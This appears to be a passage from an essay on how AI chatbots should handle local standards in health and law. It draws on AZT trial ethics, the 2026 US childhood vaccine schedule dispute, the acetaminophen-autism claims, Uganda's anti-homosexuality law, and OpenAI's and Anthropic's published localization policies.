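Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the National Institutes of Health and the CDC, the federal public health agency, defended the trials in the same journal. They pointed out that in Malawi the full course for one mother and her child cost more than 600 times the country's annual health care spending per person. A health ministry needed to know whether a short course was better than no treatment, which was what women were getting. If a trial showed only that the short course was worse than the full one, the ministry still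 wouldn't know whether to buy it. They also cited a Ugandan researcher, Edward Mbidde, who objected that Ugandans were running these studies for the good of Ugandans.

Two trials in Thailand give some support to each side. The first compared a short course with a placebo in 397 women. The short course reduced transmission from 18.9% to 9.4%, a clear result from a fairly small trial. But 37 babies in the placebo group had HIV. If the full course had prevented two-thirds of those infections, as in ACTG 076, about 12 babies would have been infected.

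The second trial, which Lallemant and colleagues published in 2000, gave AZT to all 1,437 women and varied how long mothers and babies took it. The researchers stopped the shortest course early because 10.5% of the babies in that group had HIV, compared with 4.1% on the longest course. A trial without a placebo could therefore produce useful results, as Lurie and Wolfe had said, but this one enrolled more than three times as many women.

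The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, is now closer to Lurie and Wolfe's position. Its 2024 version requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, even in a country that can't afford it. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists, or for compelling scientific reasons if missing the best proven treatment doesn't add a risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible, so the placebo groups of the 1990s would probably fail this test. But in 2008 the FDA stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the declaration and adopted a different set of rules for good clinical practice.

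The defenders' best argument depends on the scarcity of AZT, so it applies less when a chatbot gives information. A model could have told a pregnant woman in Malawi that the drug existed without leaving less of it for anyone else. She might have been distressed if she couldn't get it, but she might also have known of a charity or a relative abroad who could help.

A standard based on price can also go out of date quickly. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a year's combination treatment for HIV for about $350, when the usual price in rich countries was over $10,000. A rubric from 2000 that penalized any mention of these drugs as unrealistic would have led to bad advice within a year or so. Experts who mark a treatment as unavailable should therefore record whether the reason is price, so that the developer knows to check again.

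### When American authorities disagree about vaccines

Each country discussed so far has had one local standard, but in January 2026 the United States acquired two for childhood vaccines. The CDC publishes the national schedule, and a committee of outside experts called ACIP had long led the updates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), the CDC's acting director skipped that process on January 5 and approved a schedule that federal officials had written. It no longer recommended rotavirus and flu vaccines for all children and left the decision to parents and doctors. According to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026), the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination fell from 17 to 11.

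The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published its own schedule three weeks later. It was its first break with the CDC in 30 years, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The officials justified their changes partly by citing other countries' recommendations. They separated vaccines that 20 other developed countries all recommend from those that only some recommend. But the Congressional Research Service found that their assessment contained limited information on how common the diseases are in the United States, and almost none on Americans' access to health care. It also noted that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden made different decisions about rotavirus, although the disease had been about equally common in all four before vaccination. A country therefore can't set a good standard just by copying others. The Philippine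 panel described earlier also borrowed recommendations from other countries, but it first checked each one against local conditions.

In March, the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) suspended the new schedule while the case continues. For a healthy two-month-old, the advice on rotavirus changed as follows:

| Date | Federal schedule | AAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before January 5, 2026 | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
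| January 5 to March 16 | Parents and doctor decide | Vaccinate |
| After March 16 | Vaccinate, by court order | Vaccinate |

Under American guidance, a baby should have the first dose before 15 weeks of age. A baby who was two months old on January 5 would have been nearly 19 weeks old when the ruling came ten weeks later. Parents who had waited for the authorities to agree would have missed the age limit for the first dose.

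The suspension of the schedule looks fairly secure for now. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the administration appealed only the part of the ruling that blocked 13 people Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed to ACIP. At a hearing on October 6, one of the appeals judges complained that the lower court hadn't explained why it could block them. ACIP hadn't met since the ruling, and its October meeting was in doubt.

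President Trump has continued to support the suspended schedule. In May, he issued an executive order describing its proposals as a "guiding resource" for the government. In August, he issued another recommending fewer vaccines and splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three. CIDRAP's *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* advises families that the August order changes nothing for them. It isn't a law, and nobody makes the three separate vaccines in the United States.

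Other bodies have taken over some of the CDC's work. Landi (2026) reports in *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags* that several medical societies issued their own advice on flu and COVID vaccines in September. By May, 29 states and Washington, DC, had stopped relying only on the CDC for at least some childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Alaska had done so only for hepatitis B, and Alabama had not done so for any vaccine. The split is largely political. News From The States found in March that every state with a Democratic governor had rejected the federal guidance, while many Republican states hadn't.

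### Whose experts are local?

A developer that wants "American" feedback on vaccines could ask a federal official, a state health department or a pediatrician, and in February 2026 they might have given the same answer three different grades. Many pediatricians no longer turn to the CDC, according to PhillyVoice's *Pediatricians and health departments sidestep Trump’s CDC on vaccine guidance* (2026), so a panel of them would probably have followed the American Academy of Pediatrics. The developer needs to record the vaccine schedule each expert used and the date, because recording only that an expert practices in the United States would hide these differences.

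The model can rely on different authorities for different questions. For example, a parent in Alabama who asks about the rotavirus vaccine may have several questions that different sources settle.

| The parent wants to know | Best source |
| --- | --- |
| How well the vaccine works and how safe it is | Trials and safety data from any country |
| What the government recommends | The federal schedule in force, including court orders |
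| Whether insurance pays and who can give the vaccine | Federal and state law, and the insurer |
| What the child's doctor is likely to advise | The AAP schedule, in many practices |

Experts in Finland or Japan can help with the first row, because the vaccine works in much the same way regardless of who runs the CDC. The third row is more local, because many federal and state laws refer to ACIP or CDC recommendations, so a change in the schedule can affect coverage and whether a pharmacist may give the shot. Private insurers have pledged to cover all the vaccines at no cost through 2026, according to KFF's *Vaccine Event Policy Slides* (2026), so an answer about cost may need to be checked again in January 2027.

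If the parent asks "Should my baby have it?", the model should recommend the vaccine based on the evidence and briefly mention the dispute if she is likely to hear about it. It can reasonably give more weight to a body that chooses qualified members, publishes its evidence and votes in public than to an official who acts alone. The judge in the vaccine case described the decision to bypass ACIP as "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee", according to YubaNet. But a body that followed a good process in the past may not keep doing so, so if ACIP gets new members, the model should judge them by how they work rather than by which president appointed them.

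### Acetaminophen and autism

In September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, an American brand of acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Europe), because of a supposed link with autism. The next day, the European Medicines Agency said it had not changed its advice that pregnant women can take the drug when they need it, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time.

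Whether acetaminophen causes autism is a factual question with the same answer in Ohio and Austria, so naming the country doesn't resolve this apparent difference in standards. Because at least one side is wrong about the evidence, expert feedback from both sides of the Atlantic should count.

The best evidence supports the European position. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) followed about 2.5 million Swedish children. By age ten, 1.53% of those whose mothers had used acetaminophen during pregnancy had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. But mothers who take the drug differ in other ways, such as their health and genes. When the researchers compared siblings, one exposed to the drug and one not, the difference disappeared (hazard ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). Avoiding acetaminophen also has risks, because a high fever can be dangerous in pregnancy and doctors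 generally advise against ibuprofen in the later months.

Even within the American government, the advice differed. In a letter to doctors on the day of Trump's announcement, the FDA wrote that nobody had established a causal link, and it asked them only to consider limiting the drug for routine low fevers. A chatbot that reported "the American position" from the press conference would have overstated the FDA's advice. The chatbot should give a pregnant woman in Ohio and one in Austria the same evidence. The American may also need to know that the FDA has moved to change the drug's label, so that a new warning on the package doesn't surprise her.

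### Laws that many people consider unjust

A law can have clear local authority and still be abhorrent to many people. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes gay sex with life imprisonment, and in some cases with death. In April 2024, the country's Constitutional Court upheld most of the act but struck down its requirement that people report suspected offenses to the police.

Suppose a doctor in Kampala asks a chatbot whether she has to report a gay patient. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the law because the law is unjust, she has to guess. If it relies on the law as written in 2023, she may report him needlessly. An accurate, current account of Ugandan law protects the patient, and it is what a good local lawyer would give her.

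The model can describe a law without endorsing it or helping to enforce it.

| Request | What the model should do |
| --- | --- |
| "Could I go to prison for this?" | Explain the law and the penalties accurately |
| "Is this law right?" | Make clear that legality doesn't settle the question, and give the main arguments, including human rights objections |
| "Which of these patients are probably gay? I want to tell the police" | Refuse |

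Leaving out the penalties in protest would be dangerous, because a gay tourist who reads that Uganda is safe could end up in prison. The developer should therefore have Ugandan lawyers grade the accuracy of the first answer, but their expertise gives them no special authority over the second. Some Ugandans also disagree with their government about the law.

A model shouldn't refuse to help enforce a law just because it is controversial. Many people object to taxes or to mandatory reporting of infectious diseases, but a model can reasonably help a clinic comply with both. The request to identify gay patients is different because it would severely harm people who have hurt nobody. Developers will disagree about cases in between, and a local expert can't settle those just by citing the statute.

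### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, limits localization in OpenAI's own consumer products. Local versions may override only "guidelines", the spec's most flexible rules, except to comply with the law.

Under OpenAI's later policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization may affect the language or tone of a ChatGPT answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to remove something, ChatGPT will indicate in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything that OpenAI adds.

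This policy allows ChatGPT to give British and American users different screening ages, as long as each answer names the country. Telling only American users that acetaminophen causes autism would violate it. If a government legally required such a warning, the policy would apparently allow ChatGPT to show it with a label. Labeling the warning is much better than silent editing, though some users would still believe it.

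Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Claude should behave like a conscientious professional, which includes following relevant laws and standards, and the rule of law is one of many values it should weigh. But its conscience should act as a backstop where the law permits something terrible or itself deteriorates. On contested political questions, Claude should be balanced by default, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly. This guidance fits the vaccine and acetaminophen disputes well. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the constitution doesn't set out rules for national versions, so it is harder to predict how Anthropic would answer a government that wanted one.

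Governments have started to ask for models that follow local standards. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Its program for governments also offers customized versions with local health care information, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI for Countries Offers ‘A Clear Alternative to Authoritarian Versions of AI’*. The United Arab Emirates may want more than local information. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, which relays a report by Semafor, describes a custom ChatGPT that OpenAI is building with G42, an Abu Dhabi company headed by the president's brother. It would speak the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One source told Semafor that the UAE wants it to take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

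OpenAI's promises may not fully cover such a version. Its bans on enabling persecution, mass surveillance and other severe harms apply to every deployment, while its promises to keep facts unchanged and make omissions visible apply when OpenAI offers a product directly to consumers. If G42 ran the Emirati chatbot, those two promises might not apply, and a patient in Abu Dhabi might not be able to tell whether a missing treatment was unavailable, illegal or unwelcome to the government. Outsiders could check by asking the Emirati and global versions the same medical and legal questions, naming the UAE each time, and having doctors and lawyers who know the country explain any differences.
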